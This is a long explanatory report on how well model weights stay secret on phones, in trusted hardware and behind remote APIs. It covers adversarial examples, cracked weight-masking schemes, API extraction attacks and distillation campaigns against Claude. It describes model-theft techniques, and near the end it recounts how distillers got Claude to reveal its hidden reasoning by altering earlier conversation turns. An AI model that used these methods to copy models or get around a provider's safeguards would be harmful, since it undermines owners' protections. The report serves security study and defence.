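Keeping the weights secret makes these attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked two standard test models for microcontrollers using only the models' outputs. One sorts images into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and the other detects whether a person is present. The researchers assumed the attacker could connect to the device in place of its camera and see the model's final answer, but not its confidence scores.

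The attacker sends 50,000 images and trains a separate network on the answers. The queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on the three boards tested. The resulting copies agreed with the originals on 79% to 84% of images. The attacker could calculate a copy's gradient exactly.

The researchers used the copies to alter 1,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The ten-category model's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. The person detector's accuracy fell much less, from 86.1% to 73.4% at worst. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that an image has to change more when there is only one other answer to push it towards, and that the copy learns less from yes-or-no answers.

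These results depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker needs the device for a few hours, and the researchers sent it images from the same collection that its developers would have used for training. But similar attacks have worked on phones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a study that trained copies on apps' inputs and outputs, then used them in attacks that fooled ten real apps 66.6% of the time on average.

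Both microcontroller models were quantized, which earlier research had suggested was a partial defence. Deng and colleagues compared 20 app models with their quantized versions and found that attacks succeeded 5% to 10% less often on the quantized versions. The rounding in quantization hides the effect of very small changes, so an attacker who probes the model directly gets little guidance. Huckelberry and colleagues got around this by calculating the gradient on a copy without rounding. Their attack worked about equally well on quantized and ordinary models, so quantization isn't a reliable defence.

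An attacker could also train a copy of a model on a server by querying it, although the provider might notice or limit the queries. Remote inference therefore can't rule out adversarial examples, but it keeps the exact weights from attackers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the exact weights were far more useful than an imperfect copy.

### One copied model and many devices

Everyone who installs an app normally gets the same model. An attacker can practise on their own phone for as long as they like without the model's owner or any victim noticing. An image that fools the model there should also fool it on every other phone with that version of the app. If several apps use the same supplier's model, the image should work on those too.

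Copying the weights weakens some ordinary defences. One is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model to classify adversarial examples correctly. In a test on 20 app models, Deng and colleagues found that it reduced attack success by 37.5% on average. But someone who copies a model trained this way can look for its remaining weaknesses. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial training stopped no attacks when the attacker had an identical device. Adding randomness to the model stopped 5% at most, and almost none if the attacker could try ten times.

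Zhang and colleagues instead propose giving each user a different variant of the model. Their system, VeilNN, adds groups of units whose effects cancel out, and splits, merges and inserts layers. These changes make the original hard to reconstruct, but they don't change the model's answers, so the same adversarial examples would still work. VeilNN therefore also alters the weights slightly and differently in each variant. An image that just crosses the boundary between two categories in one variant may then not cross it in another.

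Across five attack methods, an average of 49.19% of the attacks made on one variant failed on the others, and the highest failure rate was 81.19%. The paper also calls these figures reductions in attack success, which is accurate only if every attack would have worked on identical models. That assumption is reasonable. On average, about half of the attacks still succeeded on the other variants.

VeilNN also stopped more attacks than retraining the model separately for each device, which takes far more computation. VeilNN stopped 57% of attacks when the researchers allowed only the smallest changes to the images, and 35% when they allowed the largest. Retraining stopped 44% and 30%. At the recommended settings, the variants' accuracy differed from the original model's by 3.29% on average.

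The protection depends on keeping the original model secret. An attacker who had only one variant succeeded against 45.51% of the others, while one who had the original succeeded 80.03% of the time. The protection would help much less if the owner had already shipped the original in an earlier version of its app. Attackers with several phones could also look for an image that fools all of their variants, and that image would probably work on more of the remaining phones. Zhang and colleagues tested VeilNN on standard research datasets, so it is unclear how well it would work in real apps. It is also unclear whether app stores would deliver a different model to every user.

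### Who could use an adversarial example?

Sun and colleagues found that many of the models in apps are used for security. They counted 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph or a recording. That is 59% of the apps with on-device models. Both figures may be too high, because the 872 adds together separate counts for eight software frameworks and some apps use more than one.

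One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so an attacker who learned to fool it could try the same method on all of them. More than 100 apps with models on the device offered banking or loans. Some compared a short video of the applicant with the photo on an identity card. Sun and colleagues warn that an attacker could borrow money in someone else's name. They also found six medical apps, with more than 9 million downloads in one Chinese store, where a false identity could expose a patient's records.

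By contrast, they found no security-critical uses among 1,341 apps that relied on remote models from Google, Amazon or Baidu. Developers seemed to prefer on-device models for security checks, perhaps to get an immediate answer. That preference would make some of the models that attackers most want to fool among the easiest to copy.

However, Sun and colleagues didn't try to fool any of these apps. In their 2026 review of attacks on phone models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an exposed model doesn't automatically make an app exploitable. An adversarial example works only if it reaches the model, and the phone's user normally decides what the camera sees. They consider an attacker's control over a victim's inputs a strong and rather impractical assumption.

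The objection is convincing for the skin cancer app. Its users photograph their own skin and want a correct answer, so an attacker would have to alter the photo on its way to the model. The objection is weaker for traffic signs, which anyone can tamper with. Deng and colleagues altered ten images to fool a traffic-light detector in a dashcam app with about a million downloads, and eight of them worked. They suggest that an attacker could put a misleading sign on the car ahead. But they gave the model image files, and a printed sign would have to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that stickers and clothing could fool every device with the same model, but they also sent digital images straight to the device.

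The objection is weak for identity checks and malware detection, because the person trying to cheat holds the phone and chooses what to show the model. That person may find it even simpler to try altering the app so that it skips the check or reports a false result. Deng and colleagues note that many apps now check for tampering, which makes a deceptive image more attractive. A company that lets an applicant's phone decide whether the applicant is genuine is taking a risk even if its model is very hard to fool.

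### NeuralHash

In 2021, Apple planned to compare photos that people uploaded to iCloud with a database of known child sexual abuse images. A neural network on the phone, NeuralHash, would turn each photo into a short code called a hash. The network was supposed to give different photos different hashes but similar photos the same one, so that resizing a picture would not hide it.

Before Apple launched the system, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar recovered a version of NeuralHash from iOS 14.3 and published a way to run it on other computers. The researcher Cory Cornelius then used this work to produce a collision, meaning two visibly different images with the same hash. People worried that someone could send a victim harmless-looking images that the system would report as abuse.

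Apple replied that this was a generic version and not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. It also said it had included the algorithm in the operating system so that researchers could verify how it behaved. Only after an account had more than 30 matches would a second, secret algorithm on Apple's servers check the images, and a person would then review them.

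Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a critic of the plan, called the demonstration a valid proof of concept and expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought that an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images. Even that would require hashes from the secret database and more than 30 matching images.

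*What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, an analysis on the security blog Educated Guesswork, also concludes that the collision changed little, but it separates two risks. One is forgery, or making an innocent image match the database. Apple had three safeguards against this: its secret database, the second algorithm and human review. None was perfect. For example, anyone who already had an image from the database could calculate its hash, and the second algorithm would help only if images that fooled NeuralHash did not tend to fool both algorithms.

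The other risk is evasion, which means altering an illegal image so that it no longer matches. The blog identifies no clear safeguard against this except keeping NeuralHash secret, which would conflict with Apple's promise to let researchers inspect it. But the scan covered only photos uploaded to iCloud, so Apple was already assuming that people would not try hard to avoid it.

Green had good reason to expect similar weaknesses in a new version, since the weights would again be on every phone. Apple's defenders were also right that fooling the model would not have been enough to get an innocent person reported. The safeguards against forgery did not depend on hiding the phone's model, and the second algorithm and the human review would have been out of the attacker's reach.

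## Can protected hardware keep weights secret on the device?

File encryption leaves the weights exposed while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) might protect them, because the model can run inside it. The encrypted file would go in and only answers would come out, so even a device owner with full control of the normal operating system would have only black-box access. However, it is difficult to fit a neural network into a TEE.

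### Why a whole model seldom fits

A phone's TEE has little memory. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, put it at 16 to 64 MB on devices with TrustZone. A phone language model with 3 billion 4-bit weights takes up 1.5 GB, more than 20 times the top of that range. In Llama 3 8B, a public language model, a single matrix in one of its 32 layers takes up 112 MB at 16 bits per weight.

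A small image classifier may fit in a TEE, but it will run slowly because TEEs on phones normally use only the main processor. The graphics processor (GPU), which does neural network arithmetic much faster, is outside the TEE, and the device owner can read its memory.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, measured the effect on the HiKey960, a development board with a phone processor. The board has 4 GB of memory, of which 64 MB was available to the TEE. They ran the image classifier ResNet-18 entirely inside the TEE using Occlumency, a method that loads the weights a piece at a time. Classifying a 32×32-pixel image took 0.3 seconds, and a 224×224-pixel image took 3.8 seconds. A 3.8-second delay might be acceptable for identifying a plant, but not for live video.

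### Hiding only part of the model

Early designs kept part of the network in the TEE and ran the rest on ordinary processors, an approach researchers call partitioning. Serdab hid the first layers, DarkneTZ hid the last layers, and Magnitude hid only the largest weights, about 1% of the total.

These designs are fast, but a thief can often copy the model without seeing the hidden layers. Developers usually start from a public base model, so the thief can fill in the hidden layers from that base model and then briefly train the result on the protected model's answers. Sun, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 90% of the time. A thief's copy might reach 60% if the TEE hid everything, but 85% if it hid the wrong layers.

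Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, compared partitioning designs according to which layers they hid. Sun, Jiang and colleagues cite that benchmark as evidence that hiding a fixed part of the model doesn't fully prevent theft. The secret knowledge may be in any layer, and its location varies by model and task.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues proposed choosing where the secrets will be stored before training the model. In their system, TEESlice, the developer leaves the public model unchanged, adds small slices of new weights and trains only those. Because the slices contain everything private, only they have to go in the TEE. But the developer has to train the model this way from the start, so TEESlice can't protect a model that already exists.

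TensorShield works on finished models. It looks for groups of weights that strongly affect the model's answers and respond to different parts of an image than the corresponding weights in the public model. It then simulates a theft and hides more weights until the thief's copy is at most about one percentage point more accurate than it would be if all the weights were hidden. For a ResNet-18 trained to sort images into 100 categories, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough. DarkneTZ hid more than 85% of the same model's weights and still failed to protect it.

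The table compares ResNet-18's running times on the HiKey960. GroupCover is an older design that disguises all the weights and has the GPU compute with the disguised version.

| Image size | Whole model in the TEE (Occlumency) | All weights disguised (GroupCover) | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.30 s | 0.93 s | 0.12 s |
| 128 × 128 | 1.37 s | 1.08 s | 0.63 s |
| 224 × 224 | 3.82 s | Ran out of memory | 0.86 s |

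Across four image classifiers and several image datasets, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times as fast as Occlumency on this board. On a Raspberry Pi with 32 MB of secure memory, where the GPU did not help, it was 2.1 times as fast. Copies stolen from models protected by TensorShield were only about 3% more accurate, in relative terms, than copies stolen when the TEE hid the whole model.

That security result depends on the simulated theft, because TensorShield hides what one particular attack needs and a better attack might need less. Sun, Jiang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers, and left language models to future work. TensorShield also disguises some important weights and sends them to the GPU when they would take too long to process in the TEE, so for larger models its security depends partly on how good the disguise is.

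### Letting the GPU work on disguised weights

An earlier example hid the weights 2 and −1 by adding 57 and 31, so the file held 59 and 30. For the inputs 3 and 1, a processor using the stored numbers gets 207 instead of 5. A TEE that stores 57 and 31 can correct this result. The GPU computes 207 without ever handling the real weights, and the TEE computes 57 × 3 + 31 × 1 = 202 and subtracts it, leaving 5.

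A real layer has many units, so researchers put its weights in a matrix W, with one column for each unit, and call the inputs X. Without protection, the GPU would compute XW. In the notation of Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, the TEE releases a disguised matrix O(W), the GPU returns X·O(W), and the TEE recovers XW from that. If the disguise consists of adding a matrix R, called a mask, then

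O(W) = W + R

X·O(W) = XW + XR

and the TEE has to subtract XR.

A mask in which every number is independently random hides the weights very well. But the mask is as big as W, and the TEE has to multiply X by all of it. This is exactly as much work as computing XW, so using the GPU saves the TEE nothing. In the example above, the TEE needed two multiplications to correct a calculation that takes two multiplications.

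Designers therefore give the mask a structure that reduces the work of computing XR. In a low-rank mask, every column is a weighted sum of the same few columns. If W has n rows and n columns, the mask is R = ABᵀ, where A and B each have n rows but only r columns, and Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. The TEE multiplies X by A and then multiplies the small result by Bᵀ. For one row of inputs, this takes 2nr multiplications instead of n². With n = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

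But such a mask can shift each column of weights in only 8 independent directions out of 4,096, so most of the information in the column survives. Suppose a mask of rank 1 adds 50 to both of one unit's weights and 30 to both of another's. The weights 2 and −1 become 52 and 49, and the weights 1 and −4 become 31 and 26. Anyone who knows that the mask adds the same number to both of a unit's weights can still tell that the first unit's weights differ by 3 and the second unit's by 5.

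Other cheap disguises have similar problems, as the analysis by Zhou, Li and colleagues shows.

| Disguise | Work for the TEE | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random mask | As much as the original calculation | Almost nothing |
| Low-rank mask | A small fraction of it | Everything outside a few shared directions |
| Changing a few weights | Very little | All the other weights |
| Shuffling the columns | Only copying | Every column, in the wrong place |
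| Rescaling the columns | One division per result | The proportions within each column |

The weights that stay visible are most useful to a thief when the base model is public. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the thief can identify the disguised columns by comparing them with the public ones.

### MirageNet

In *MirageNet* (January 2026), Zheng, Li and Ding proposed a more elaborate disguise for image classifiers. It applies to kernels, the small blocks of weights that a classifier slides across an image. MirageNet splits each kernel into one part unique to it and other parts shared by all the kernels in the layer, adds decoys, and shuffles the order. The TEE stores what it needs to put the results back together.

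The researchers measured the protection by dividing the accuracy of a thief's copy by the accuracy of a copy made with only black-box access. A ratio of 1 means the exposed weights didn't help the thief. Across their tests, the ratio averaged 2.6 without protection, 1.14 with GroupCover and 0.56 with MirageNet.

A ratio of 0.56 shows that the attacks tested failed. It isn't stronger protection than a ratio of 1, because a thief can ignore the disguised weights and get back to 1. MirageNet also relies on parts that are the same across a whole layer. Attacks published later in 2026 removed similar shared masks, although those studies didn't test MirageNet.

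On AlexNet, an older image classifier, MirageNet processed about 71% as many images per second as the unprotected pipeline, compared with 56% for GroupCover. Zheng and colleagues reported no speeds for the other three models they used. The abstract gives the reduction in overhead as 16%, followed by a note to replace that figure with the real value. It is probably best to wait for a finished version before relying on any of these numbers.

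### Reusing the noise

Some designs also hide the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In TransLinkGuard, a system for language models, the weights are in a secret order, and the TEE has to rearrange the inputs to match. Someone who could see the inputs before and after the rearrangement would learn the order, so the TEE adds random noise to them. It must then subtract the effect of the noise, which again means multiplying the noise by the whole weight matrix.

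Saini, Jiang and Liu measured how much this protection slows a model. They applied it to Llama 3 8B on a server with an Intel TEE and an Nvidia A100 graphics card. With fresh noise each time, the model took 187 seconds to produce the first piece of its answer to a typical short prompt. Preparing a few noise patterns and their effects in advance, then mixing them in new random proportions each time, cut the wait to 3.61 seconds.

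The shortcut also makes the system insecure. Because the TEE makes the noise by mixing ten patterns, the noise can vary in only ten independent ways, while the data it should hide has 14,336 numbers. An attacker who collects enough samples can learn to recognise the noise and filter it out.

Saini and colleagues tested this on simulations of the protocol. The attack always succeeded when the attacker had enough samples to characterise the noise, and always failed with fewer. Recovering the secrets of one layer took about 6 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. At 6 minutes per layer, all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original, and ran 13 times as fast as the protected version because it no longer needed the TEE.

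Preparing more noise patterns only made the attack take proportionally longer. The attack also doesn't need a public base model, unlike most attacks on these systems. But it works only if the attacker can choose what goes into the TEE's masking step. It also works against TransLinkGuard only if TransLinkGuard uses prepared noise, which Saini and colleagues argue any practical version for large models would have to do.

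### A flaw shared by several disguises

*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper, broke five widely used methods of disguising weights, which mainly shuffled and rescaled columns. It then proposed a new method, ArrowCloak, which also adds a mask of rank 1. The paper argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that some modern cryptography relies on.

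Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that the security argument for ArrowCloak runs in the wrong direction. To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as a known hard problem is to solve, its designers needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem. The designers instead showed that ArrowCloak can be written in a form that resembles the hard problem. Many easy problems resemble hard ones. For example, x² + 5 = 14 is easy to solve, but some other equations with squares are extremely difficult.

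Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that a bad proof doesn't make a system breakable, so they also tried to break this one. They had only the public base model and the disguised weights, and never queried the protected model. In six tests on models for text, images and image generation, they matched at least 99.92% of the disguised columns to the right public ones. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

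They then tried masks of higher rank on BERT-base, a small language model. At rank 64, the copy agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. At rank 512, agreement fell to 48%, which is no better than guessing, since the task was to classify text as positive or negative. But many of BERT-base's matrices are only 768 numbers wide. By the formula above, undoing a mask of rank 512 on one of them takes 2 × 512 ÷ 768 = 133% of the work of the original calculation, so a mask that is strong enough to be secure no longer saves any work.

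In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues showed that the problem goes well beyond ArrowCloak. They found that the disguises in seven published systems were all combinations of the four in the table above that take little compute, and that no combination of the four hides the weights properly. Their attack assumes a public base model, several differently disguised versions of the same weights, and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the training data. It worked on ArrowCloak, on TSQP, which rescales the weights, and on LoRO, which uses a low-rank mask.

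The tests covered an image classifier, BERT-base, and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the average accuracy of the thief's copy.

| Protection | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.1% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four cheap disguises together | 90.0% |
| Whole model hidden | 62.5% |

These disguises gave almost no protection. The researchers ran each test only once, but the gap between 90% and 62.5% is too large for that to matter much. A more important limitation is that they tested only each system's method of disguising its matrices, not the complete system.

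Regularly changing how the weights are disguised can weaken the protection, although regular changes are good practice with passwords and keys. Each new version hides the same weights slightly differently, and comparing versions reveals more than any one of them does.

### The proposed repair

Zhou, Li and colleagues also proposed a repair, which mixes the columns of the matrix with each other and does the same with the rows. With this repair in place, their attack produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as if the whole model were hidden. But accuracy varied a lot. On one task, the copy of the smaller Qwen2.5 model was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for one made by a thief who had no weights.

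The repair's inventors ran the same attack without adapting it to the new disguise, and they say they can't guarantee the repair's security. ArrowCloak looked just as good in 2025 against the attack it was designed to stop. The new repair is probably not a good way to protect a valuable model, since its inventors haven't yet tried hard to break it.

It is also unclear whether masking is fast enough. In their prototype, one of the 12 layers of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the repair and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU was working for only about 5 or 6 milliseconds of that, and the rest was spent disguising the data, moving it between the TEE and the GPU, and recovering the results. A better-engineered version would surely be much faster, since this one was written partly in Python and passed data through network sockets. But the 0.4% figure above counts only multiplications, so it leaves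 out most of the time masking adds. Sun, Jiang and colleagues report that an earlier masking system, ShadowNet, added 150% to 160% to the running time of two image classifiers on the HiKey960.

### Where the research is concentrated

The number of failures partly reflects how much effort has gone into this one problem. Tsiatsikas and colleagues systematically reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and counted 44 that proposed defences for models on devices. Of these, 27 (61%) aimed mainly to protect the owner's intellectual property, and 15 split up the model, for that purpose or others. Only 5 of the 44 dealt with large language models, all from 2024 or 2025.

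None of the 44 defences was designed to stop adversarial examples, even though 6 of the 17 attack papers studied them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues consider this a critical gap. It may be less serious, because a defence that kept the weights secret would also make adversarial examples harder to find. But if the weights leaked, few of these defences would offer any further protection. VeilNN, which gives each user a different variant of the model, appeared after the review's cut-off.

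The review also covers several attempts to make the TEE bigger or faster, which would make masking unnecessary. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own memory. Saini and colleagues note that these can have gigabytes of protected memory, enough for many of the models that run on phones. ASGARD, a 2025 research system, also uses virtual machines, but it works on existing Arm chips and gives the protected model secure access to an accelerator. In a separate 2026 review, Huang, Zheng and colleagues still describe the available defences for phones as partial, and say they reduce speed or make deployment harder.

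### GPUs with built-in protection

The simplest solution would be to make the GPU part of the TEE, so that it could safely use the real weights. Nvidia already sells such GPUs for data centres. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU starts up in a protected state and exchanges data with a protected virtual machine over an encrypted link. The GPU has to prove that it is genuine and correctly set up before it releases its keys. The weights stay protected on the main processor, on the link and in the GPU's memory. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu and colleagues tapped the same link when it was still unencrypted.

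*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that this protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and that the slowdown is close to zero for one with 70 billion. The masking schemes slow models far more, and they rely on disguising the weights in ways that later research may undo.

But these GPUs are not reaching ordinary edge devices. Liu and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that mature support was largely limited to recent Nvidia chips for servers, and Zhou, Li and colleagues wrote a month later that many ordinary devices still lacked it. Researchers have built versions for Arm devices, including StrongBox in 2022, but a model owner can't rely on them until manufacturers put them in phones. Even then, app developers would have to support older phones for years or give up the customers who use them.

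Faster hardware would also not solve the problem of physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that makers of TEEs have achieved very low overheads partly by giving up resistance to such attacks. That is reasonable in a data centre, where the cloud company controls who can get near the machines. On a phone or camera, the person the TEE is supposed to keep out can take the device apart.

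The studies in this section mostly set that problem aside. The attacks on partitioning and masking all assume a perfect TEE, and so do the defences. Zhou, Li and colleagues list separate research that doesn't make this assumption, including HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that took weights from TEE-protected networks through a side channel.

If protected GPUs became common on phones, they would still change the argument for remote inference considerably. A device owner with administrator rights, or a malicious app that controlled the operating system, could no longer copy the weights from memory. A thief would need physical equipment or a flaw in the chip, which might make it not worth the effort to steal a model that costs a few hundred thousand dollars to replace. The owner of a model worth many millions would be betting that no customer with a laboratory could defeat a chip designed mainly to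 block software attacks.

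## What does a remote server protect, and what stays exposed?

Remote inference limits everyone outside the provider to black-box access from the start, which trusted execution environments try to do for a device's owner. The user's phone never stores the model file, loads the weights into memory or runs the model on a chip whose emissions could reveal them. Anyone who wants to copy the model must either reconstruct it from its answers or break into the provider's systems.

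### What the provider controls

Every request to a remote model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can require an account, limit the number of requests, withhold details such as confidence scores, and ban customers who behave suspiciously. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) consider black-box access some protection in itself. But they note that an easily accessible service also attracts attackers, and that defences can make the service worse for honest customers.

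The provider can also repair a flawed model for everyone at once. If a pattern on a pair of glasses fools a face recognition model, the provider can retrain the model and switch all its users to the new version the same day. A developer who ships the model inside an app has to wait for users to update, and can do nothing about copies that people have already made.

People can copy a model by querying it, whether it runs on a server or on their own phone. On their phone, they can query it as often as they like, for free, and the model's owner doesn't see the queries.

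### Small models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models on Amazon and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Both services trained models for customers and answered queries through an API, the channel one program uses to send requests to another. Some of the models were logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and a bias, and convert the total into a probability. The conversion is public, so each probability gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 answers are generally enough to recover them all.

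Decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it, needed a different method. That method used the confidence scores to tell the branches apart.

| Service | What the model was trained on | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Census records | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Credit records | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
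| BigML | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

The copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input tested. BigML charged at least $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so even the longest attack could have cost as little as $0.40 to $20. Tramèr and colleagues had trained the target models themselves, as stand-ins for other customers' models.

The obvious defence against copying is to return only the answer, without a confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies of several types of model that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

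### One layer of a language model

These methods don't work on large language models, which are far bigger, contain more complicated layers and take words as input instead of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to give a score to each of the l words, or pieces of words, that could come next:

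scores = W · g(p)

Here p is the text and g(p) is the list of h numbers. The number of possible words, l, is much larger than h. In LLaMA 7B, a public model, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

Suppose h is 1 and there are three possible words, with weights 2, 3 and −1. If the hidden number is 5, the scores are 10, 15 and −5. If it is 4, they are 8, 12 and −4. The scores are always in the ratio 2 : 3 : −1, so an attacker who sees enough of them can tell that h is 1 and work out the weights, except for their overall scale, because doubling all three weights and halving the hidden number would give the same scores. With a larger h, the scores vary in h independent directions. The attacker can count these directions to find h and can recover W, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

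Carlini and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

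OpenAI confirmed that every value of h was correct. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract any other layer and no immediate practical use for this one, but they described it as the first precise information anyone had taken from a deployed model of this kind.

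The attack used an API option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen words. It cost a tenth as much when the API also returned the words' probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can make such a change for all its customers at once, including those with legitimate uses for the option.

### Training an imitation

Someone can make a working copy of a model without recovering its weights, by training another model on the original's answers. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) did this with embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. These models turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, which search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. The copies were trained cheaply from BERT, a public language model, and mimicked the commercial models accurately.

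Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had done this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed figures a year later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning.

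That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look strange for a software developer. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. An app developer gets no comparable information when someone copies a model from a phone.

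But Anthropic could not stop the copying by banning accounts. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the banned ones. Copiers also get instant access to a model updated on the server. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

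In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, Anthropic's figures were much higher. The table shows those reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, with daily averages calculated from them.

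| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

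The increase since February may be partly due to better detection, but distillation continued on a very large scale after Anthropic began publicising it.

### How the accused responded

The US government supported the accusations in September 2026. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. It listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as sources.

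Some details in the advisory are questionable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of both, so it could only have contributed to later versions. One of the models that Moonshot supposedly distilled, GPT-oss-20b, is a public model whose weights anyone can download. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists, but they don't refute the main accusation, for which Anthropic has published much more specific evidence.

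China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

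The accusation is about fake accounts and broken terms of use. The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique, but that doesn't address either charge.

It is harder to say how much distillation helped. In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. A lab that lacks its own training process for some skill can improve enormously with a little data from the best model, but most distillation is fairly benign processing of data the lab already has.

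The number of exchanges therefore doesn't measure how much of Claude anyone copied. The resulting models have their own architecture and mostly their own training, and they imitate the original mainly in the skills the copier asked about, whereas a file taken from a phone contains the model itself. A small model that does one job, such as reading identity cards, would be easier to imitate completely.

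### Making the answers less useful

Providers have started to change what their models return. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic encrypts it, but customers' software has to send the encrypted text back with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people training other models on Claude's output found they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation. For its newest models, Anthropic now rejects requests with these changes or removes the reasoning from them.

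EconoTimes reports that, in early results, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99% and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These figures are impressive if they hold up, but Anthropic measured how much data distillers could get, not how good their models were. A 99% reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave the equivalent of 1.5 million, ten times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

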